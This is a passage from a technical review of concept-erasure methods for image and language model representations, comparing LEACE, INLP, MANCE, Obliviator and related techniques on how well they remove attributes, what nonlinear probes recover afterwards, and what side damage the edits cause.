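Pairs of images that differ only in the concept are a third source. In *BioPro*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 synthetic photographs per gender, pairing each image of a man with an image of a woman that matches it in other respects. They subtracted the representations within each pair and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these differences. Because the two images in a pair have similar scenery, the subtraction removes most of the scenery's correlation with gender. For text-to-image generation, they used paired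 prompts instead, such as "a photo of a male person who works as a doctor" and its female version.

Like R-ClArC, BioPro edits only some images, but it uses the opposite rule. It projects out gender when the image has only a *weak* component along the gender direction, so that the caption for an ambiguous figure reads "person", and keeps the original representation when the person's gender is clear. The method is designed for captioning and image generation, so its success there doesn't establish what a classifier uses. Its synthetic pairs are the valuable part for an amnesic experiment, which could apply the resulting projection to every image and keep a fixed set of class names, provided the pairs differ only in gender.

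### Removing whole classes from CLIP

A prompt can also name the class itself. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, want CLIP to stop recognising chosen classes without any retraining or images. The simplest approach is to put the text vectors of the target classes into a matrix T and project the images onto its nullspace:

P = I − T(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ.

Every edited image then has a score of exactly zero for every target class. Similar classes suffer as well, because the projection removes whatever their names have in common with the targets. Mishra and colleagues therefore soften it. Their matrix W minimises

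‖W − I‖² + λ‖WT‖² + μ‖WR − R‖²,

where R contains the text vectors of the classes to keep. The terms ask for a small edit, small target vectors and unchanged vectors for the other classes. The minimum has a closed form, and it approaches the plain projection when μ is zero and λ grows without limit.

The table shows CLIP's accuracy before and after this softened edit. In the first four datasets, the targets were 40% of the classes.

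| Dataset | Target classes, before | After | Other classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 82.2% | 0.4% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
| Stanford Dogs | 80.4% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 50.3% |
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 83.8% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 71.8% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 40.9% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 25.6% |
| AWA2 (animals) | 89.6% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 88.3% |
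| Tiny-ImageNet | 55.4% | 9.3% | 53.8% | 48.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 60.5% | 8.3% | 58.7% | 52.2% |

For the last two datasets the team fine-tuned CLIP before the removal, so these results concern an altered encoder.

The loss on other classes is greatest where the classes resemble one another, as with birds and dogs, and smallest for the varied objects of Caltech101. When the team dropped the term that protects the other classes, accuracy on those classes fell further, to 68.5% on cars, 42.5% on dogs and 88.6% on Caltech101. This variant is the closest one tested to plain projection. The loss also depends on how many classes are removed. When the team removed only three at a time, no other accuracy they report fell by more than 2.3 points.

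Complete removal came with lower accuracy on other breeds. In a tuning run on Stanford Dogs with λ = 100 and μ = 1, CLIP still recognised 4.8% of the target images, and its accuracy on other breeds was 58.9%. In the main result, it recognised none of the target images, but its accuracy on other breeds was 50.3%, almost nine points lower. These figures are approximate, since a second run listed with the same settings left 7.6% accuracy on the target images.

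The drop in accuracy on the target classes is not evidence about what CLIP uses, because under the plain projection a target class can win only if every other class scores below zero, whatever the image contains. Removing the target names from the list of possible answers would give the same result, and it could never turn a correct answer for another class into a wrong one. Projection has an advantage only if other people will write their own prompts, for example with a synonym for the removed class. *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation* also removes classes without images, and *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP* (2025) extends the goal to removing an object from some visual domains while keeping it in others.

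The losses on the other classes are more informative because they don't follow from the definition of the edit. They show how much CLIP's scores for the remaining breeds depend on directions that their names share with the names of the removed breeds.

Mishra and colleagues do not show that the target classes are gone from the embeddings. Their "membership inference attack" score is the fall in accuracy on the target classes minus the fall on the other classes, and involves no attacker. Cai and colleagues did train new classifiers after a comparable projection in a ResNet-18, and a linear one still recognised most images of the deleted classes.

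## What nonlinear readers recover after linear erasure

Linear guardedness makes the groups' average representations equal, but the spread around those averages can still differ between groups, and a nonlinear probe can use that difference to recover the concept. The strength of the amnesic argument depends on how much such a probe recovers and whether the classifier could recover it too.

### Equal averages, different groups

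Two groups with the same average can differ in spread, as in the earlier example of a number that is 2 or −2 in one group and 1 or −1 in the other. The groups can also overlap, as when a number follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 3 for faces with glasses and 1 for faces without. The number for a random face with glasses is then further from zero than that for a random face without 80% of the time, so distance from zero detects glasses with an AUROC of 0.80.

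A concept can be even harder to detect when it is encoded in a combination of features. Suppose the representation is two numbers, x1 and x2, each 1 or −1, which are equal for faces with glasses and opposite for faces without. Each number is 1 half the time in both groups, so both groups average (0, 0) and neither number alone indicates whether a face has glasses. But |x1 + x2| is 2 with glasses and 0 without. LEACE leaves the representation unchanged in both examples.

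An eraser could also equalise the groups' covariance matrices, which would deal with both examples. But three numbers can have the same averages and covariances in both groups even if their product is always 1 with glasses and −1 without. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) proves more generally that if all averages of products of up to N coordinates are the same in every group, no polynomial of degree N predicts the group with lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's expected loss within a group is at least the loss of its average prediction. For a polynomial of degree N, the average prediction depends only on those averages of products, so it is the same in every group, and guessing it every time does at least as well as the polynomial.

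Real representations contain more than one of these patterns. *MANCE* removed LEACE's direction and then, as an extra step, the two directions along which the groups' covariances differed most. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the language model Llama-3.2-3B, a nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 89.6% after LEACE to 55.1%, the majority rate, after the extra step. For the attribute "Male" in CLIP's representations of faces, the extra step did not lower the probe's accuracy, which was 37.3 points above the majority rate before it and 37.7 points above afterwards.

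### Four encoders, one set of faces

The most careful measurement on images comes from He and colleagues. They used four encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text; DINOv2, which learned by matching the outputs of a second copy of itself; and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches of images. On CelebA, they erased one attribute at a time with LEACE and trained new probes to predict it. Before the main experiment, they chose 100 pairs of an erased attribute and a task attribute, of which 85 had enough images in every combination of the two attributes. They also kept 80% of the identities sealed until the main experiment, so they couldn't have tuned the test to the result.

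No person appeared in more than one part of the data. Based on the reported proportions, each eraser was fitted on about 93,000 images, and each probe was trained on about 23,000 others. The nonlinear probe was a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons.

| Probe for the erased attribute | Average AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit the eraser | exactly 0.5 |
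| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| MLP, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The ranges cover the four encoders. The top row holds by construction, so only the other two rows test the erasure.

Sampling error in the group averages could explain the small linear remainder on new people. He and colleagues estimate that it could give a linear score an AUROC of up to

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

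where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of fitting images, p the share with the attribute, and Φ the normal distribution function. With d = 768 and n = 93,000, this comes to 0.55 for an attribute that half the images have and 0.58 for one that a tenth have. The measured values are about what sampling error would produce. Sampling error in the averages can't account for the MLP's 0.86 to 0.90.

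An MLP might appear to recover the erased attribute by predicting the task attribute and inferring the erased one from it. He et al. therefore also gave each probe the true task label, measured AUROC only among images with the same label, and took the higher score from a linear probe and an MLP.

| Encoder | AUROC within task classes, after LEACE | Share of the original advantage over chance that remains |
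|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3% |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5% |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5% |

For CLIP, these figures imply an AUROC of roughly 0.915 before erasure. To a probe of this kind, LEACE removed almost nothing.

### Why another study found only a few points

*MANCE* also erased CelebA attributes from the same version of CLIP, and its results look far more reassuring. After LEACE, a new MLP was on average only 6.4 points more accurate across all 40 attributes than always guessing the majority label. After INLP, the gap was 5.5 points. The paper gives a range of 4 to 7 points for the older erasers, including IGBP, a nonlinear method.

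Much of the gap comes from the choice of metric. AUROC doesn't depend on how common an attribute is, but points above majority accuracy depend on it heavily. The table shows the best possible accuracy for a score with an AUROC of 0.88, assuming the score is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

| Share of images with the attribute | Majority accuracy | Best accuracy | Points above majority |
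|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 79.7% | 29.7 |
| 20% | 80% | 86.1% | 6.1 |
| 5% | 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 |

A probe that recognises two attributes equally well can thus score 30 points above the majority rate on a common one and almost nothing on a rare one. Many CelebA attributes are rare, and the average in *MANCE* mixes them with common ones. After LEACE, the probe was 40.0 points above the majority rate for "Wearing Lipstick", 37.3 for "Male", 30.3 for "Smiling", 25.0 for "Heavy Makeup" and 21.7 for "High Cheekbones". These five attributes account for 60% of the points summed over all attributes. About 42% of CelebA's training images show men, so the majority rate for "Male" is about 58% and the probe's accuracy was roughly 95%.

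At the other end, twelve attributes scored exactly 0.0. On a test set of 300 images, an exact zero suggests that the probe gave every image the majority label. He and colleagues left out attributes that fewer than 5% of images have. That rule excludes six attributes, including baldness, moustaches and hats, and all six scored zero.

The *MANCE* probe also received much less training. It trained on 1,200 images, which is about 60 positive examples for an attribute with a 5% share, whereas He and colleagues' probes had over a thousand. It used a single hidden width of 128 neurons and took at most 200 training steps. He and colleagues' MLP made up to 200 passes over its data, gave both groups equal weight in its loss, and averaged three training runs.

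*MANCE* also trained its probe on the same images it used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the group averages identical on those images, so the probe can't learn the linear remainder in new images. By the formula above, that remainder is at most 0.87 for a common attribute when the eraser is fitted on only 1,200 images. An attacker with separate labelled photographs could exploit some of it.

The two studies are therefore consistent. *MANCE* also finds that when an attribute is common enough to show up in accuracy, most of it survives linear erasure. For rare attributes, a score of zero from a small probe is weak evidence that erasure removed any information about them.

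### Erasing the class from the pixels

Quirke and Belrose erased the class label from the pixels of three sets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and the house numbers of SVHN, and then trained networks from scratch on the edited images. Because there are ten classes, LEACE removes at most nine directions from the pixel values, and the images remain easy to recognise. After erasure, no linear classifier of pixels can beat a constant guess on the images used to fit LEACE, so whatever a network learns must come from nonlinear patterns.

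They measured how hard the learning was by description length, which is the area under a curve of validation loss against the number of training images. A network that needs more examples has a larger area. They also tried three ways of removing quadratic information, meaning differences between the classes' covariance matrices:

- QLEACE moves each class to a shared average and covariance matrix with the smallest possible change. In one dimension, it multiplies a class's deviations from its average by the ratio of the shared standard deviation to the class's own. It needs each image's label.
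- ALF-QLEACE applies LEACE and then deletes directions along which some class's covariance matrix differs most from the average. It treats all images alike, but leaves some quadratic information.
- A gradient method adjusts the pixels directly until the averages and covariances nearly match, with a penalty for moving far from the original picture.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 with normalised pixels. MLP and LeNet are simple networks, while ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 are modern image classifiers.

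| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient method | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE made learning slower but never prevented it. Quirke and Belrose describe its effect as roughly equal across architectures, but on these normalised images the effect ranges from a 19% increase for the MLP to a 2% increase, within the margin of error, for ConvNeXt V2. ConvNeXt V2, a modern network, had almost no trouble learning classes from images that were useless to a linear classifier.

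The value of 1.67 shows a danger of erasers that use labels. Early in training, the modern networks did worse with QLEACE than with any other eraser. After about 16 epochs their loss dropped sharply, and they ended with a lower loss than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Pixel values originally have the same range in every class, but QLEACE stretches each class differently, so each acquires its own range. A sufficiently flexible network learns to identify the class from these ranges, even though the covariances match.

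ALF-QLEACE can't add such a clue, but both modern networks learned more easily after it than after LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing the directions of highest variance itself helps training. They tested this by normalising the pixels first, but the results were inconclusive. They advise caution with all the quadratic methods they tried.

For amnesic probing, the experiment shows that nonlinear layers can do a whole classification task with no linear signal in their input. It doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary images would do so, because every network here could adapt to the edited images. Earlier work by Belrose and others, which the paper builds on, gives some reason to think ordinary networks also depend on more than averages and covariances. Early in training, networks did well on synthetic images that matched real ones only in such simple statistics, but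 they later lost this ability.

### Erasers aimed at nonlinear readers

If matching averages isn't enough, a stricter goal is statistical independence, which means that the edited representations have the same distribution in every group. No reader could then predict the concept better than by guessing. But independence is difficult to achieve and to verify.

An early approach was to compute many nonlinear features of the representation with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and then erase the concept linearly from those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops readers that are linear in the chosen features, but another reader can recover the concept by applying a further nonlinear function to them.

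Their own method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to minimise a measure of dependence called HSIC. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K holds the similarities between representations, L the similarities between concept labels, and H subtracts averages. The value is high when examples with similar representations tend to share a label. For suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if representation and concept are independent. Obliviator works in rounds:

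1. Train an encoder whose output has low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with what should be kept: the original representation, the current one and, if available, the task labels.
2. Find functions of the output that correlate with the information to be kept but not with the concept, and use them as the input to the next round.

*MANCE* follows the probe instead. It repeats these steps 60 times:

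1. Train an MLP to predict the concept from the current representations. (It retrains this probe only every eighth round.)
2. For each representation x, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited representations, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
3. Take the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest at x, keep only the part that lies along those local directions, give more weight to directions with more variation, and scale the result to length one. Call it u.
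4. Replace x with x − λ(x·u)u, where λ is small enough that x moves by at most a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

Steps 2 and 4 are meant to keep the edited vector similar to those that real images produce. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions of greatest covariance difference. On the CelebA attributes, it reduced the average excess over majority-class accuracy from 6.4 points to 0.0 when it only had to preserve attributes unrelated to the target.

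There is some reason to doubt that zero. For methods that work in rounds, the paper reports the round in which the probe comes closest to majority accuracy on the test images themselves. Near 50% accuracy, a score on 300 images has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so choosing the best of many rounds favours these methods over LEACE, which has only one result. MANCE also uses one MLP to find the concept and another to check that it has gone, so a different kind of reader might still find it.

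An MLP could miss a concept that another classifier recovers. In an artificial example, the representation is a number between 0 and 1, and the concept switches on and off across a hundred narrow bands. An MLP that trains briefly tends to learn smooth functions and would probably stay at chance, and HSIC with a wide kernel would also be close to zero. A kernel classifier with a narrow enough kernel compares each new example only with its closest neighbours, and would do well with a few thousand training examples. Akbari and colleagues report that a suitable classifier can still partly recover the concept even after erasers that fine-tune the whole language model. One probe at chance is therefore not evidence of independence, and a serious check needs several kinds of reader.

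Other methods approach independence differently. A 2025 method by Saillenfest and Lemberger, density matching, aligns the distributions of the groups. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) propose an autoencoder in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Its encoder turns x into an erased vector e(x), and its decoder must rebuild x from e(x) *and* the concept label c. Training minimises

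‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c),

averaged over the data, where d is the decoder. Because the decoder gets the concept for free, the encoder has no need to store it, but it has to store everything else.

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and e(x) is independent of the concept, then e(x) keeps as much information about x as any representation independent of the concept can. The proof assumes that x consists of the concept and other content independent of it. This assumption fails for gender and beards, and for water and waterbirds, because each pair is correlated. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach this ideal. Simai and colleagues tested their method on language-model representations, as Akbari and colleagues did with Obliviator.

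For amnesic probing with a fixed head, an eraser must return a vector that the rest of the network can take as input. MANCE does, although the paper tests the edited CLIP vectors only with probes, not with a classifier. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions, as *MANCE* points out, so it can't go back into the network. The autoencoder can avoid this problem by decoding every image with the same concept value, whatever its true label. The decoded vector has the original format, and it is independent of the concept if e(x) is.

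### What recovery says about the existing classifier

If accuracy doesn't fall after LEACE is applied at a middle layer, the later layers may still be using a nonlinear trace of the concept. This is plausible because an MLP recovered most facial attributes from LEACE-edited representations in the measurements above, and the later layers of an image network are usually larger than that MLP.

A failed nonlinear probe would make the null result more convincing only if the probe is a fair stand-in for the classifier's layers. An MLP trained on 1,200 images is not, because the layers of an ImageNet classifier learned from over a million images and may respond to patterns that the MLP could not find.

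An MLP's success at recovering the concept doesn't prove that the network still uses it, because the MLP has its own weights, just as a linear probe does. In the example where two numbers are equal for faces with glasses, an MLP given both numbers recognises glasses every time, but a network whose next layer takes only x1 as input receives no information about glasses.

He et al. took CLIP's vectors just before the image encoder's last step, a linear projection into the space shared with text. The zero-shot head is also linear, so CLIP's choice of class depends only on linear functions of the erased vectors. After LEACE, the average difference between any two class scores is the same for images with and without the attribute, up to sampling error. The classifier could still respond to the attribute if it changes the spread of those differences, but it has no layer that could combine features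 nonlinearly as the MLP does. An AUROC of about 0.9 for a newly trained MLP is therefore compatible with a classifier that has lost nearly all access to the attribute. DINOv2 and MAE come without a classifier, so there is no existing use of the attribute to discover. Its recovery still matters for privacy because an attacker can train any kind of reader.

When a concept is erased at a middle layer, researchers can pass the edited representations through the network's remaining layers and train a linear probe on the input to the final head. This check takes little compute and is more informative than training a new MLP on the edited vectors. If the probe's accuracy on new images exceeds chance by clearly more than sampling error would explain, the remaining layers have turned a nonlinear trace of the concept back into a linear one that the head could use. Whether the head does use it depends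 on its weights. If the probe stays at chance, a linear head can make little use of the concept, and unchanged classification accuracy becomes much stronger evidence that the classifier can do without it.

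## Damage to information that was not the target

A fall in accuracy after erasure is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the erased concept if the edit also destroyed other information the classifier needs. This holds even when no probe can detect the concept afterwards. An eraser may remove more directions than the concept requires, or directions that also carry other information. It may also produce vectors so unlike ordinary ones that later layers process them erratically.

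### How a probe leads INLP to the wrong features

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma study INLP under conditions that should favor it, where some features of the representation encode only the concept and predict it perfectly, and the rest encode only the task. They prove that a concept probe trained to maximize the margin may still give weight to the task features. This happens if the task features separate the two concept groups among the points nearest the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept features.

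For example, suppose the class is whether a face is smiling, encoded in the first number, and the concept is whether it has glasses, encoded in the second. A quarter of the faces with glasses lie at (1, 1), a quarter at (1, 2) and half at (−1, 3). Faces without glasses lie at the same points with both signs reversed. Half the faces in each group smile, so the class and the concept are uncorrelated.

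The sign of the second number always identifies glasses, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 1) has a larger margin, √2, so the probe learns that direction and INLP projects it out. The first number then becomes half the difference between the two original numbers. This damages a head that uses only the first number and never relied on the glasses information in the second. It was always right before the edit, but afterwards it gets a quarter of the faces wrong and gives another quarter a score of exactly zero. A new probe can still predict glasses from what remains, so INLP runs a second round, which erases everything.

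Mean projection and LEACE avoid the mistake in this example. The group averages, (0, 2.25) and (0, −2.25), differ only in the second coordinate, so both methods change only that coordinate and the head stays perfectly accurate.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on text. They trained classifiers only on examples with one value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP with the head fixed. In an artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) whether or not class and concept were correlated. On MultiNLI, where the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the concept.

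Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the artificial task, where class and concept agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. The projections had mixed the concept into the features that the head used.

The proof concerns vectors and applies to images whenever its assumptions hold. The experiments show only that the failure occurs in language models.

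### Random directions and restored labels

Elazar and colleagues introduced two controls for damage to other information. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this hurts the task as much as removing the concept does, the loss of dimensions alone could explain the drop in accuracy. The second restores the concept's true label by attaching a vector of 32 numbers to each erased representation, with one learned vector per label value, and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy stays low, the eraser must have removed something the task needed besides the label.

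Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer applied both controls to three erasers in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They erased grammatical labels from BERT, whose word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before erasure.

| Erased label | Eraser | Directions | After erasure | After random removal | With label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
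| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
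| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The choice of eraser greatly changes how important a property appears. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers performance by 21 points with INLP and by 4 with LEACE. Both drops exceed the loss from random removal, which suggests that the property matters, but INLP makes it appear about five times as important as LEACE does.

For the two finer labels, random removal did even more damage than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link in these cases. The greater damage is partly due to the control's design. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing. INLP's directions overlap, and in a parallel experiment on masked words, removing 738 of them lowered the rank of the data (its number of independent dimensions) by only 425. Matching the two removals by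 number of directions therefore made the random one much more destructive than INLP.

Restored accuracy can exceed 94.1% because the label adds information and the prediction layer has had new training. Elazar and colleagues found that attaching labels to unedited representations added 3 to 4 points, so the right baseline is about 97% or 98%. Mean projection and LEACE come close. INLP falls short by about ten points for grammatical relations and five for fine part of speech, which is direct evidence that it removed other useful information.

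The random control has the opposite weakness when an eraser removes only a few directions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied sentence pairs whose correct answer depends, by design, on exactly two features. In one RoBERTa model, erasing either feature or both with INLP changed accuracy by less than half a point. Erasing the answer label itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 79.8%, while a linear probe for that label dropped to about 41%. Removing a few random directions did nothing either, so the control could not distinguish an unused feature from an ineffective erasure. (A purely linear head could hardly have stayed at 78%, since it would itself have been a far better linear probe, so a nonlinear step probably followed the erasure.)

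A classifier can also pass the label control without having used the erased concept. In the bird example, LEACE lowered the accuracy of the head that ignores the background from 84.1% to 69.0%. Attaching the true background label and retraining raised it to 86.6%, which passes the control. The fair comparison is with unedited representations that also have the label attached, which reach 88.8%. The remaining gap of 2.2 points is side damage, because LEACE mixed the noise in the background number into the evidence for the bird.

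### Evidence from image networks

These comparisons of erasers come from language models. The same geometry applies to image encoders, but the percentages don't carry over. INLP removes more directions than necessary from any vectors in which its probes miss part of the difference between the group averages. An image concept usually has two values, so mean projection or LEACE removes one direction, and the random control will often show almost no effect.

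Yet removing even one random direction can reduce accuracy. On Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues replaced the estimated artefact direction in P-ClArC with a random vector. Accuracy dropped severely in every case, whereas using the estimated direction improved accuracy on data containing the artefact. Researchers therefore need to run this random-direction control on each network. Fitting the same eraser to shuffled concept labels would be a fairer control, because the resulting random direction tends to follow the directions in which the representations vary most, so it is more likely to affect something the head uses.

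Bareeva and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of synthetic birds and placed ten kinds of background object only in images of one class. They then used P-ClArC to project out the ten object directions. On images without the objects, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. ResNet18's scores match those of a network that gives every image the same label. The team ran no random control, but the object directions evidently also carried information that the networks needed to tell birds apart.

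### Vectors the network never normally produces

An edit can also hurt performance by creating combinations of values that no real image produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common ways of editing a language model's internal states, such as shifting them along a difference of averages. All three moved the states further from their natural distribution than natural samples are from one another. Erasers edit representations in a similar way, although none of the three methods was concept erasure in an image network.

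Some of these departures are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the representation by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the layer's output. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs.

Suppose that representations lie at (2, 2) or (−2, 2) when a concept is present and at (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when it is absent. A later neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), which is zero for all four points. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which moves (2, 2) to (2, 0), where the neuron outputs 1. If later layers use this output to lower the correct class's score, accuracy falls because of a neuron that is inactive on every real image. LEACE preserves the overall average, so it moves (2, 2) to (2, 1), where the neuron still outputs zero. Adding the average back after a projection is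 a simple precaution, though it doesn't rule out the problem. This kind of damage requires nonlinear layers after the erasure, because a linear head has no inactive neurons to activate.

### Forty facial attributes and their neighbours

*MANCE* contains the most systematic measurement of side damage in image representations. The study erased each of CelebA's 40 attributes from CLIP embeddings and trained new probes before and after the edit to measure the effect on the five attributes most correlated with the target and, separately, on the five least correlated. For "Male", the most correlated attributes are lipstick, heavy makeup, no beard, attractiveness and five o'clock shadow.

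The test limits how far average probe accuracy on the five controls may fall. For a method that works in steps, the test selects the step within this limit that brings the target closest to chance. In the table, the first number is how many of the 40 attributes a method could edit within the limit, and the number in brackets is how many of those it brought within half a point of majority accuracy.

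| Method | Correlated controls, 1 point | Correlated controls, 3 points | Uncorrelated controls, 1 point | Uncorrelated controls, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 20 (11) | 37 (16) | 39 (15) | 40 (16) |
| INLP | 40 (26) | 40 (26) | 40 (26) | 40 (26) |
| Obliviator | 2 (2) | 15 (15) | 15 (15) | 29 (29) |
| MANCE | 40 (23) | 40 (30) | 40 (32) | 40 (35) |
| MANCE++ | 19 (15) | 34 (28) | 39 (35) | 40 (39) |

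MANCE++ preserves non-target information much better than Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method. Both do worse when the control attributes are correlated with the target, so most of their side damage falls on attributes related to it. INLP stays within every limit but leaves more of the target recoverable, at about 5.5 points above majority accuracy on average. Plain MANCE also stays within every limit, because it can stop after a very small edit. MANCE++ begins with LEACE and a covariance step, and it can't undo either.

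No eraser can completely remove an attribute while fully preserving a control that is strongly correlated with it. Suppose two attributes each appear in half of all faces and have a correlation of 0.8. If the edited vectors contain no trace of one attribute, no probe can predict the other from them with more than 60% accuracy, because a more accurate probe would also predict the erased attribute better than chance. Some failures under the strict limits therefore reflect the choice of controls.

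The one-point limit is also small for a test set of 300 images, where it amounts to 15 answers out of 1,500. Against correlated controls, LEACE plus the covariance step stayed within the limit for 12 attributes. MANCE++ edits the resulting vectors further, yet it stayed within the limit for 19. Further editing can't restore lost information, so noise probably accounts for some of the difference.

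The study attributes its success to keeping edits close to natural representations. As evidence, it reports that a version without this constraint stayed within the limits for only 3 and 20 attributes against correlated controls. But this version also replaced the separate step size λ for each vector with a single value, 29.31, the average that MANCE++ used on language models. Using the same average λ can move some vectors much farther. Suppose two vectors have components of 0.01 and 1 along the direction to be removed, and each may move by 0.5. Then λ is 50 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and applying the average to both would move the second by about 25. If the unconstrained version uses λ in the same way, it may have failed because its steps were too large rather than because it lacked the constraint.

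### Removing one bias can strengthen another

In CLIP, side damage can take the form of a stronger association. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, define the bias of an embedding v between two groups as cos(v, d1) − cos(v, d2), where d1 and d2 are the groups' directions. The embedding might belong to the query "a friendly dog", and the groups might be labradors and pit bulls. Projecting out a background subspace orthogonal to both directions leaves the dot products with d1 and d2 unchanged but shortens v. The bias between breeds is therefore multiplied by

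‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖ = 1 / √(1 − c²),

where P projects onto the background subspace and c is the cosine between v and Pv. With c = 0.6, the bias grows by 25%. If the subspaces aren't orthogonal, a further term can raise or lower it.

Rescaling a query's embedding can't by itself change which images the query retrieves, because it multiplies the query's similarity to every image by the same factor. Likewise, rescaling an image's embedding doesn't change its zero-shot class. Erasure can change decisions because the remaining influences then account for more of the score. For example, if a score is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, its correlation with each is 0.71, and removing one part raises its correlation with the other to 1.

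The proposed alternative, WRING, rotates the embedding:

v′ = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖ w,

where w is a vector of length one in the background subspace that makes the same angle with every background group. Let the axes stand for indoors, outdoors and breed, and let v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projection gives (0, 0, 0.8), which raises the cosine with the breed axis from 0.8 to 1. WRING gives (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which favours neither background and keeps the cosine with breed at 0.8.

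Gerych and colleagues compared the methods on four image datasets and three CLIP models, measuring bias by the make-up of the top search results. Projection changed the bias for an untargeted concept much more than WRING did. However, they reported the absolute size of the change, which counts reductions as well as increases. The experiments therefore show that projection disturbs other biases unpredictably, but the claim that it generally strengthens them rests mainly on the algebra.

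They also classified hair colour on CelebA after removing gender bias. For each attribute, they divided the images into groups, and the table gives the accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 72.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Projection | 78.9% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| WRING | 80.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Projection and WRING both raised accuracy for the worst gender group and slightly lowered it for the worst groups on the other attributes. WRING's advantage over projection is small, and it did worse on skin tone. The gender figures correspond to exactly 131 correct answers out of 180 without editing, 142 with projection and 145 with WRING, and CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men. If they are the worst group, WRING classified only three more of their photographs correctly than projection did.

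### Damage that nobody has labelled

All these tests can detect damage only to labelled attributes, a limitation that *MANCE* acknowledges. Most image collections have far fewer attribute labels than CelebA. The measure in *MANCE* also averages over five controls, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. It relies on accuracy, which barely changes when a rare control is damaged or a rare target is recovered.

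Label-free metrics, such as the cosine similarity between original and edited vectors, measure how far an edit moved the representations but not what it removed. If a concept occupies a single direction with a thousandth of the total variance, deleting that direction barely moves any vector but still erases the concept. Looking at the images that lie furthest along a removed direction can help identify what was lost, but only if a person recognises what those images share. Bareeva and colleagues, for example, found pale skin this way along their "reflection" direction.

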